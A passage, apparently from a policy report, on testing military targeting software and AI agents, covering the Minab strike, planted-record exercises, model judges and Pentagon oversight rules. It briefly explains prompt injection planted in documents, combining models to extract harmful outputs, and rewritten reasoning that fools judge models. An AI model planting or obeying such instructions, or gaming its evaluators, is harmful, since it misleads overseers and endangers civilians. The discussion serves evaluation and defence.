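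John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army was mistaken in treating the operation of a largely automatic system as an easier job that needed less training. He thought it needed more, because the crew had to know the system well enough to tell when it was wrong. The Tornado crew's fate supports this view, though the time available would have limited even an expert. At Minab, by contrast, the target was a building, and the relevant evidence had been visible for years.

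### Time, workload and independent information

A planning staff can work out in advance how many targets it has time to check properly. If a analysts have T hours each, and comparing old and new images of one site takes τ hours, the share of N targets they can check is

aT / (Nτ)

up to a maximum of 1. Ten analysts with 36 hours each and half an hour per site can check 720 of 1,000 targets. If software doubles the list to 2,000 without speeding up this comparison, the share falls from 72% to 36%. The additional staff hours have to come from somewhere, or the commander has to accept that some targets go unchecked and choose which ones.

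Central Command reportedly chose to check mobile targets first, which made sense for hitting them, since a launcher may leave within hours, but was a poor choice for protecting civilians. If a launcher has driven off, the strike wastes a missile, but a building stays in place when its occupants change, so a strike based on old information can kill civilians. Staff could instead have started with sites that had old imagery and were near homes, roads or public entrances, or delayed strikes on any of these sites they could not check in time.

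People also get worse at finding errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When one picture in 100 contained one, they missed 30%. Volunteers who seldom found anything gave up sooner, even though the pictures were no harder. Target reviewers may be in the same position, because most of the records they see are presumably correct.

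More review time helps only if reviewers can use it to learn something new. An Israeli officer described spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, which was too little time for much research. But an hour spent rereading the Minab record would not have revealed the error, while a web search for the place might have found the school's site within minutes. The civilian-harm team would also have added information, because it would have started from where the civilians were instead of from the target database.

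Independent sources also have faults. According to Wes Bryant, a former official in the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon's no-strike list, which names schools, hospitals and mosques to avoid, was well known to be out of date. The cuts had stopped the centre's work on updating it. A reviewer who checked the list, found no school and approved the strike would have mistaken an omission from one old list for confirmation that another was correct.

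### Planting stale records

Testers could measure whether a targeting process catches stale records by planting some. They would do this in an exercise, on a copy of the database, because a false record that leaked into the real one could get somebody killed. The test could run as follows:

1. Testers choose places whose use has changed, such as former bases that are now housing, and confirm their present use from recent images or visits.
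2. They enter each place in the copy under its old classification, among thousands of correct records.
3. The usual staff build and approve a strike list at wartime speed, without knowing which records are false.
4. Testers note where the process stopped each false record, which evidence exposed it, and how many valid targets the staff rejected by mistake.

The false records must be rare to allow for Wolfe's effect. An exercise with 60 false records among 6,000, or 1%, would take about six days at the pace of the first day in Iran. If the staff caught all 60, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 5% of such records. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice.

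The exercise should measure the people and the software together as well as separately. Take a hypothetical test with 100 planted records:

| Who checks | Stale records caught |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 70 |
| Reviewers alone | 60 |
| Both, if they miss records independently | 88 |
| Both, as measured | 68 |

The expected 88 comes from 100 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.4). In the measured result, reviewers act on 65 of the software's 70 warnings and dismiss five. They also find only three of the 30 stale records that the software misses, because they have come to assume that a record without a warning is current. Together they catch 68 stale records, two fewer than the software would alone. A programme that tested the software and the reviewers only separately would have predicted that adding reviewers would improve the result.

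An even simpler test would catch a failure like the analyst's lost note. A tester enters a note in each intelligence tool saying that a site has become a school, then checks whether the target record changes. This takes no statistics, but it needs someone whose job covers both the intelligence tools and the target records. At Minab the link between the two was missing, so the test would have failed the first time anyone ran it.

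None of these tests would necessarily have found the school, because somebody had to examine the real record to do that. An audit of a random sample would at least have shown how common wrong records were. If one record in 100 is wrong, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong record. Central Command would have learned from such a result, before it chose a pace for the first day, that it could not safely ignore the warnings.

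### Checks added since the strike

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but nobody has published how many stale records they miss or how often they raise false alarms. Their addition suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it does not prove that Maven was defective before.

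The new functions may also encourage the reliance that the inquiry reportedly criticised. Staff who expected Maven to flag old records, even though it was not designed to, will presumably expect it even more now. An exercise with planted faulty records could show whether reviewers have become less careful, especially with faults the new check was not built to find.

Some targeting experts want software to check each target automatically against public services such as Google Maps. That could well have shown that the target in Minab was a school. But an enemy could also easily protect an arms depot by listing it online as a kindergarten. The software should therefore refer any mismatch to a person for investigation rather than automatically remove the target from the list. Central Command has refilled a handful of its civilian-harm posts, according to Straight Arrow News. That gives it a few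 more people to investigate.

Central Command has been slower to learn from the strike itself. Analysts normally assess the damage from an attack in three stages. For the Minab strike, they finished the first two within a week and found that the US had hit the school. The third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. An official told Cohen that the independent investigation replaced it, but another source said that both could have gone ahead together. Cohen's sources also said that the command shared what the investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran from the same databases.

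## Testing language models and AI agents that keep changing

After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that changed what the platform does, so any earlier test was of a product that staff no longer use. With most weapons, testers can see when this happens because someone issues a new version. Systems built on language models change more often, sometimes without anyone issuing a new version.

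A language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that can carry out commands. For example, if the model outputs a command to search a database, the program runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This continues until the task is finished. Many agents also save notes and reload them in later sessions.

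### How a test result expires

Suppose testers measure how well an agent summarizes intelligence on possible targets. A month later the vendor replaces the model with a newer one that is better on average but may be worse at Farsi place names. A programmer adds "be brief" to the agent's standing instructions, and the summaries stop mentioning how old the imagery is. Someone adds a sixth database, full of stale records like the one at Minab, to the five that the testers used. Each of these changes makes the test result less relevant, although only the first involves a new model.

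A new data source can also change the agent's instructions. A language model receives commands and documents as one stream of text, so an enemy can plant an instruction in a document to ignore a certain site, and the agent may follow it. Testers can't check in advance for every instruction an enemy might plant.

Changes to an agent's saved notes are the hardest to notice because the model, instructions and version number remain the same as on the day of the test. After three weeks of use, an agent that keeps reloading an early guess from its notes may treat it as established fact.

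US Army Cyber Command already uses AI agents that change while in service. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, described the approach in October 2026 (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*). Staff watch the agents, retrain them when necessary and gradually let them do more on their own. Humans still check all the work, and the command reconsiders daily and weekly which tasks need checking.

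Extending trust in steps is sensible, but each retraining restarts the count of failure-free trials. If an agent completes 60 tasks a week without a serious mistake and staff retrain it every week, testers using the rule of three can never show that its failure rate is much below 5%, however long it has been in service.

### Running the old tests again

Engineers use regression testing to check software that changes. They keep a collection of tests that the program has passed and rerun them all after each change to see if anything has stopped working. For ordinary code, these tests take little effort to run and the results are informative. The same input nearly always gives the same output, so if a test that used to pass fails after a change, the change is probably the cause.

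A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt because the software usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Engineers can make it always pick the most probable word, but the outputs can still vary. When a computer serves many users, it processes their requests in groups that change over time. This can change the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the results. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked, and that changes the text that follows.

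Suppose an agent passes each of 200 tests 90% of the time. Engineers run every test once before and once after an update that has no effect on performance. About 18 tests will still pass the first time and fail the second (200 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the engineers could spend days looking for faults that don't exist.

Engineers therefore have to run each test many times and compare pass rates. If p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly

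n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real drop. With these values, detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 runs of each version, so all 200 tests would take 136,000 runs per version.

Pooling the tests takes far fewer runs, since 680 spread over the whole collection can detect the same fall in the average. But the most important groups of tests still need separate pass rates. If the pass rate on ten tests about hospitals falls from 90% to 50% and the other 190 tests gain about two percentage points each, the average is still 90%.

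Testers also need a way to decide whether an output passes. Two summaries can use different words and both be right, so a test can't just compare the new text with the old. One solution is to check the agent's actions instead, for example that it looked up the date of the imagery before it recommended a target. Software can do this reliably, but the check doesn't establish that the recommendation was good.

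### Small errors over twenty steps

An agent that is usually right at each step can still be wrong most of the time by the end. Suppose it takes 20 steps to prepare a target file and gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single mistake spoils the file, the share of correct files is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

For 95% of the files to be correct, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

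This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that the chance of getting one right is the same whatever happened at the others. That is often false. If half the files are easy, with 99% of steps right, and half are hard, with 91% right, the average per step is still 95%, but the share of correct files is

(0.99²⁰ + 0.91²⁰) / 2 ≈ 0.48

The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If a check after each step catches and corrects four mistakes in five, each step is in effect right 99% of the time, and about 82% of the files will be correct. But one mistake can also make later ones more likely. An agent that picks the wrong town at step three may carry out the next ten searches perfectly and fill the file with accurate information about the wrong town. Because accuracy per step is a poor guide to accuracy per file, testers have to run the whole task many times.

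### Thirty days from release

In a January 2026 AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Hegseth directed the department's AI office to arrange for the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The memo lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

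Newer models are usually better, so slow testing leaves users with faults that the vendor has already fixed. If a vendor releases a model every 90 days and testing takes 30, a department that waits for the results uses a superseded model a third of the time. Deploying each model on release would instead mean using an untested one for that time.

Thirty days is long enough to run many automated tests if they are ready on the day of release. It is too short for much testing with soldiers, given that the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in 90-day cycles. Testing is also harder because there are more vendors. According to War on the Rocks, in May the department increased the number of companies whose frontier models it authorises on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each releases a model every three months, the department will receive a new one about every 11 days and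 have two or three under test at any time.

So far the department has moved more slowly than the memo requires. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal for staff, only on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That was nearly eight months after the memo, though adding a new vendor is presumably slower than updating an existing vendor's model. War on the Rocks also reports that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

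One of those projects, Agent Network, is much closer to combat than an office chatbot. Launched by the department on 25 June, it uses AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options within seconds. According to the Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, it builds on Palantir's work for Maven and does not select or strike targets by itself. The department also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The agents' role could grow. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a revision of US targeting doctrine approved in April describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

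The department's manual for operational tests of AI, DoD Manual 5000.101, offers little help with that promise because it does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning. The Department of Defense intends to extend it when test procedures for these kinds of AI "mature". Vendors commonly use reinforcement learning to train language models, so many agents fall under both exclusions. The general duty to carry out operational tests remains, but testers have no specific procedure to follow. A programme could voluntarily adopt the manual's requirements that would suit agents well, such as continuing to test during operations and keeping pace with changes to the model.

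Newer rules do not appear to fill the gap. The software instruction that took effect in September contains no procedure for testing an agent in a mission. It does require a record of AI used in software development, including versions and significant datasets, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A similar record for every fielded agent would at least show when a test result no longer applied. A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June calls for standardised testing methods, but according to War on the Rocks, it neither makes an office responsible for assurance nor funds it.

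The department's AI office has been working on guidance for generative AI. Officials cited this work as one reason a council on responsible AI had stopped meeting between late 2024 and August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). As of early December 2026, no public document seems to give operational testers a procedure for language models comparable to the one they have for image recognisers.

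### Eight assumptions about the thing under test

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that a procedure for testing agents would need more than a longer list of tests. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. A practice counted if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They then identified what each method assumes about the system under test and found eight assumptions that hold less well for agents.

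| What established methods assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and try examples of each | It combines its tools into actions that nobody listed |
| Testers can specify the inputs | It picks which sources to query |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | Staff connect new tools, databases or agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Variation at one step affects the next, and notes carry over between trials |
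| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its notes accumulate while the version stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | One agent's free text becomes another agent's input |
| A human operator can supervise the system | It works too fast, or changes too much, for the operator to follow |

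The assurance case may include real test passes and a clearly worded claim, but the argument that connects them fails. A programme can then meet every procedural requirement without good reason to expect the fielded agent to behave as it did in the tests.

Richard and colleagues illustrate this with imagined scenarios from command and control, the work of directing forces in an operation. In one, an agent that recommends how to reassign units proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts behaviour into classes would put both proposals under "reassign a unit" and try one example. If that example were the maintenance unit, the agent would pass, and the tester would not have tried the proposal that leaves the main force exposed. The tester could create a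 separate class for screening units, but would have to think of that danger first, and then of every other dangerous combination of unit, place and time.

In another scenario, an agent maintains a shared map of ships for a naval task group. When one watch officer relieves another, the agent hands over the map along with its own inferences, and doesn't mark which entries are observations. A contact that the agent guessed was a fishing boat on Monday may be listed as a confirmed fishing boat by Wednesday. The officer can't tell how far to trust the entry, and nothing prompts a new test because nobody has changed the software. Deleting the agent's stored information at every handover would restore the system that the testers approved, but the agent is there to provide continuity between watches.

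Groups of agents add another problem, because agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which an attacker tried to get harmful outputs from two language models. The attacker succeeded less than 3% of the time with either model alone, but 43% of the time by combining them. Because the attacker combined the models deliberately, the 43% figure doesn't predict how often a military team of agents would fail by accident. But the result does show that testing each agent separately isn't enough to approve a team.

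Most of the analysis is reasoning about methods, because hardly anyone has published tests of agents in command and control. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments. They supplemented the documents with about a dozen interviews with people they found through personal contacts, and they could not see classified work. Their finding that a method is missing therefore applies only to the public record. A classified programme may have solved some of these problems, although nothing in that record particularly suggests it.

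### Ten narrower claims

There is currently too little evidence to support a broad claim, such as that an agent is safe to use in a headquarters. Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as methods improve.

Three conditions limit what the agent does: it has a stated role and context, testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, and software checks high-consequence actions against formal rules before they take effect. The third is close to a run-time monitor and probably the easiest to establish. A checker placed where the model's output becomes a command can block, for example, any order to a unit that the commander has not released. It can't enforce an instruction as vague as "support the main effort". The agent's role is harder to define than a driverless car's operational design domain, because an enemy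 will try to create conditions outside it.

Three more claims deal with change over time: that testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, that they can trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was justified, and that corrections reach every place where the wrong information has spread. To support the first claim, testers run the same task repeatedly from the same starting state and measure how much the results vary. They can also keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and periodically give it a sample of the fielded agent's inputs. If the two start to respond differently, the fielded agent's notes are a likely reason. This comparison requires continued access to the old model, which a vendor may have withdrawn.

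Corrections could matter a great deal in targeting. Suppose an agent notes that a building is a barracks, includes this in a summary and passes the summary to two other agents. If an analyst later corrects the original note, the summary and everything based on it remain wrong. At Minab an analyst's correct observation failed to reach one record, and in a system of agents a correction might have to reach dozens of copies before the next strike list.

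The last four claims, which concern teams of agents, are that testers have examined the assembled team and can explain where its results differ from tests of its members; that they can observe the messages between agents; that they can trace a failure to its origin and measure how errors spread; and that they can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group. To measure how errors spread, testers can plant a false statement in one agent's message and see how far it travels, much like planting stale records in a target database. Small effects will be hard to measure. In a comparison that Richard and colleagues cite, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

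Many of the proposed methods come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. Richard and colleagues also leave open how much change should trigger a new test or a withdrawal from service. They recommend that approval carry an expiry condition and a named owner, so that someone keeps reviewing the decision to field an agent.

That only works if somebody monitors the agent in use. GAO surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still plan for this. The Army has begun to look for tools. DefenseScoop's *Army moves to assess AI’s ‘unpredictable behaviors’ and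 safeguard autonomous systems* (2026) describes a contract for a prototype called GUARD, meant to detect unpredictable AI behaviour.

The biggest omission is the human operator. Richard and colleagues identify supervision as the eighth assumption but propose no claims for it, because the evidence would have to come from experiments on people, which their review did not cover. Yet the department emphasises human judgement more than any other safeguard in its announcement of Agent Network. Richard and colleagues also point out that judging whether an operator trusts an agent too much requires first measuring the agent's reliability. A high approval rate could mean that the agent's recommendations are good or that officers have stopped reading them, so Richard and colleagues suggest recording how often officers reject a recommendation and why.

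### When one model marks another's work

Nobody can read 136,000 transcripts after every update, so developers often have a second language model, called a judge, score each record of what the agent did against a set of criteria. Because the judge is used to measure the agent, it needs to be validated for that particular use, as a simulator does.

People have to supply the standard for that validation, and their standards can change. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shreya Shankar and colleagues, 2024) studied nine practitioners using a tool that helped them build automatic graders. The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they added new criteria and reinterpreted old ones as they saw what the model produced, which the paper calls criteria drift. The study was small and did not involve military tasks, but the problem seems likely to be at least as bad for a question like "is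 this a sound course of action?" A programme can reduce the drift by having people grade a trial batch, settle the criteria, and then use them to grade a fresh batch.

Later research has found faults in model judges. Richard and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark in which experts had marked records of agents at work, and no model judge did well on every type of task. In other experiments, verdicts changed when researchers reworded the criteria without changing the meaning. Rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the rate at which judges passed failed runs by up to 90%. Judges can do well in favourable conditions, and one that gathered its own evidence before scoring came close to human reliability on software tasks. Richard and colleagues conclude that model judges are better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certification.

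If testers know a judge's error rates, they can correct for them. Let p be the agent's true success rate, s the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and f the share of failed runs that it passes by mistake. The judge will report a success rate of

q = sp + f(1 − p)

so the true rate is

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

If a judge model passes 82% of outputs, and people who graded a sample found that it passes 95% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones, then 80% of the outputs are actually correct.

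But these error rates can change when the agent changes. Suppose an updated agent succeeds only 70% of the time but writes more persuasive explanations, so that the judge now passes 60% of its failures. The reported rate is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 84.5%, which is two and a half points higher than before even though the agent's true success rate has fallen by ten points. Testers would notice the drop only if people graded a new sample after the update, so each update requires validating the judge again as well as retesting the agent.

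A judge built on the same model as the agent is a particular worry because it may make the same mistakes as the agent, just as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes as one another. Using another vendor's model for the judge probably helps, but testers should still measure how often the judge and the agent are wrong on the same cases.

### The evaluation harness

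Much of this work is the same for every model, so it makes sense to build the testing software once. Such software, called an evaluation harness, gives a model a set of tasks, records what happens and scores the results. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose a harness, along with benchmarks designed for government work. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) reports that the programme, called MYSTIC DEPOT, was to serve many projects and run on unclassified, classified and physically isolated networks.

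The harness had to test any vendor's model through a common interface, monitor it continuously, attack it with hostile prompts and simulate a failing network. It also had to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, to find out whether the team achieves "better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone", according to the requirement quoted by Michael Peck, a defence journalist. That comparison could show when reviewers make the software's results worse, as in the hypothetical test with 100 stale records.

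The benchmarks had to resist gaming, because a vendor that knows the tasks can train its model to do well on them without making it better at the job. According to ExecutiveGov, companies also had to show how they would break a mission into measurable tasks, set fair baselines using open models and keep the benchmarks up to date. In September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* had already described the department as lacking standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended or adaptive uses.

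A working harness would make the 30-day goal more realistic, because testers could start on the day a model came out. They would still need to test each agent as its users have set it up. Two headquarters might run the same model with different instructions, databases and notes, so a good score for the model would be only the first piece of evidence about either headquarters' agent.

Companies had until 24 March to respond, 13 days after the announcement. Neither office appears to have named a winner or described a finished harness by early December. In August the department was still relying on benchmarks provided by vendors, according to War on the Rocks.

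## Who tests, who approves, and whether they are independent

A vendor that supplies the benchmark for its own model is evaluating its own work. For major weapons, US law divides evaluation among several bodies to prevent this, although most of them answer to someone who wants the weapon to succeed.

### Paying, seeing and stopping

The developer, usually a company, tests its product first. The developer works for a programme manager, an official in one of the armed services who has to deliver the weapon on time and within budget. The manager normally pays for the government's tests from the same budget, so every extra trial leaves less money for the weapon.

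Each service has a separate agency for operational tests, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. These agencies answer to the head of the service that wants the weapon, not to the programme manager. In 1983 Congress decided that this was not independent enough and created DOT&E. Its Director reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress, and has a legal right to the department's test data. GAO explains that the law also requires the Director to approve the operational test plans of major programmes. These programmes may not go into full-rate production until they have finished the tests and the Director has reported on the results.

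| Body | Who pays for its testing | Data it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The programme, through the contract | All its own | Delivery of its product |
| Programme manager | The service's budget for buying weapons | Whatever the contract entitles the government to | Acceptance of the product |
| Service test agency | Usually the programme | Its own results, and developers' data that the programme shares | Nothing directly, but it can report a failure |
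| DOT&E | The defense secretary's budget | Any test data it needs, by law | A major programme's test plan, and so full-rate production |
| Chief AI office | The department's central budget | Data from projects it runs or supports | Its own projects |
| Congress | Its own budget, including GAO's | What the department reports and GAO finds | Funding |

Only Congress, among the bodies in the table, can overrule a defense secretary who wants to use a weapon. Refusing a test plan delays full-rate production, but the services can already have hundreds of aircraft by then, as they did with the F-35. The law also defines a major programme mainly by its cost, which is a poor guide for software because a new version of a target recogniser may cost very little. The Director can also put cheaper programmes under oversight, but whether they receive it depends on the Director's choice.

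The chief AI office has two jobs that can conflict. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) describes it as principally responsible for developing and deploying AI across the department and also for overseeing responsible use. A 2021 memo quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025) made the office's head the department's senior official for data and AI. The department has since moved the office under the under secretary for research and engineering, who therefore leads the adoption of AI and also supervises developmental testing, the first government check on it.

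### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It sets out which weapons need an extra review. As Lawfare points out, it does not ban any weapons, although many people, including some inside the department, believe it does.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous when its operator sends it against three tanks at a crossroads, but autonomous when the operator tells it to attack any T-72 it finds.

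Both kinds must go through verification, validation and realistic developmental and operational testing, whether or not DOT&E oversees the programme. Testers must test against an enemy who adapts and look for unexpected behaviour. The aim is "sufficient confidence" that the system works as intended and that failures are rare and limited. The directive doesn't quantify this confidence, so it doesn't determine how many trials a programme needs.

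After the initial operational test, programmes must test any further change to confirm that critical safety features still work. DOT&E can order extra tests for each new "operating state", which for a missile might be searching, tracking or homing. Changes to how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. These state-based triggers suit ordinary software better than learned models, because a retrained recogniser can behave differently in every state even when the states themselves have not changed.

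The directive also requires proof that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data, so that they can correct any unintended behaviour.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. At the first review, they check that the programme has a test plan. At the second, they check, among other things, that testers have assessed the system in realistic conditions and that someone will monitor it for changes in its environment, data and use.

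An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved. The directive does not define a substantial difference. A working group that includes DOT&E can advise on whether a weapon needs a review, but only if a service or agency asks it to. Programme managers on a tight schedule have an incentive to treat a retrained model as a minor update.

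Weapons exempt from the senior review include all purely semi-autonomous weapons, as well as supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles. A Patriot battery guarding an air base would probably be exempt, although Patriots in a largely automatic mode shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in urgent cases, but this waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules.

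Outsiders can't tell how well the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that no weapon was known to have gone through the review since it was introduced in 2012. There may have been few candidates, or officials may have classified every system as semi-autonomous. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked which systems were under review, the department declined to comment on any particular weapon.

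### Targeting software that fires nothing

The directive applies only to weapons. Maven finds and ranks targets but fires nothing, so on the most natural reading the directive does not cover it. On the same reading, it does not cover an unarmed drone that searches for targets or a language model that summarises intelligence about them.

The department could also treat the platform and the missile as parts of one weapon system. That system would be semi-autonomous, because the definition covers software that identifies and prioritises targets while an operator keeps control of the decision. The testing rules would apply to it but the senior review would not, and the software would have the same errors under either classification.

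The department told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. But the directive sets no minimum time for operators to decide and doesn't require them to consult independent information. An operator who approves every recommendation after a few seconds is therefore still formally in control.

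President Trump's June memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to apply. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as central to an argument in Washington over whether military AI has adequate safeguards. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

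### Half the staff and a board that grants waivers

The directive requires DOT&E to set standards for realistic tests, judge whether programmes meet them and help decide which changes need more testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law, and cut its staff from 94 to 46. War on the Rocks reports that the office had seven days to carry out the order and has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

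When DOT&E drops a programme from oversight, the service's test agency can still test it, but nobody outside the service has to approve the plan or report the results to Congress. Some of the dropped programmes may have needed little supervision. The risk is higher for AI, because DOT&E has fewer people to develop methods for systems that change every few months.

In November 2025 Hegseth also ordered the department to reduce test oversight and simplify its requirements, according to GAO. The January 2026 AI strategy then created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring that are not set by statute. The board cannot excuse a major programme from the operational test required by law, but it seems able to waive requirements in Directive 3000.09 and the manual on testing AI, which are department policies. This could make the directive's own waiver,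 which covers only the senior review, much less important.

The chief AI office cannot fill the gap. Its Responsible AI Division had only three of its ten authorised staff in February 2026, and Military Times reports that officials did not expect to hire more during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The principles behind that plan are also weak as rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that they come from a memo and are not a formal instruction. Four of the ten officials GAO surveyed said their projects' requirements did not align with the principles.

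### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies both to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and to use rigorous testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This standard is demanding because developers normally claim only that a system works inside its operational design domain.

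The memorandum required the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October. The president's science adviser and the national cyber director are to review the methods, which are to be published only "where appropriate", so the public may never see some of them. A separate plan for computing resources should include an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

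The memorandum still leaves no single office responsible for assurance, which is a serious weakness. An office that writes a test method may lack the staff to run it, the right to see a vendor's data or the power to hold back a model that fails.

### Delay costs lives too

The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran one day after 28 soldiers died there. A tester who delays a defensive system by three months may never learn who died without it. When a fielded weapon kills the wrong people, the harm is much easier to see, so officials may give it too much weight.

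Suppose a hypothetical drone defence would save two lives a month, so delaying it for a three-month test would mean six more deaths. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance the system has a fault that would kill 40 people before anyone found it. If the test is certain to expose the fault, and developers can fix it quickly, testing saves eight lives on average and is worth the delay. If the test has only a 50% chance of exposing the fault, it saves four lives on average and is not worth the delay.

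Supporters of faster fielding also have good evidence that the old system was slow. GAO found in June 2025 that the expected average time to deliver a first usable capability was about 12 years across 79 major programmes, up from 10 years across 82 programmes in 2019. Separate offices often duplicated each other's reviews of the same equipment, and War on the Rocks, which criticises the present state of testing, calls the removal of non-statutory barriers long overdue.

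People often blame testing for problems it only reveals. GAO calls it the "canary in the coal mine". Programmes start with unrealistic plans, tests expose the faults, and the repairs cause delay. Without testing, soldiers would be left to find the faults.

GAO recommends bringing testers in earlier, when faults are cheaper to fix, and testing in short cycles with virtual copies of the product. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions in 2024. One of its reports called for a strategic shift in how the department buys weapons, and another recommended more investment in digital engineering and in people who can use it. Both bodies want faster testing, but following their advice requires skilled testers.

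The board's 2008 task force on developmental testing examined why so many weapons were failing their operational tests, often because they were unreliable. It found that the services had lost many experienced government testers to cuts since the 1990s, and that some developmental tests took place with little government involvement or access to the contractor's data. Poor engineering and unrealistic requirements also contributed to the failures.

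Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead a new project on autonomous warfare, propose to rely more on results from the field. "Competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems grow and which the department cuts, they wrote in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is a realistic test, and users can quickly learn that a drone won't fly, but they are much less likely to learn that it hit the wrong truck, because they often have no ground truth. Waiting for combat results also means that soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences of the first failures.

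### Borrowed test results

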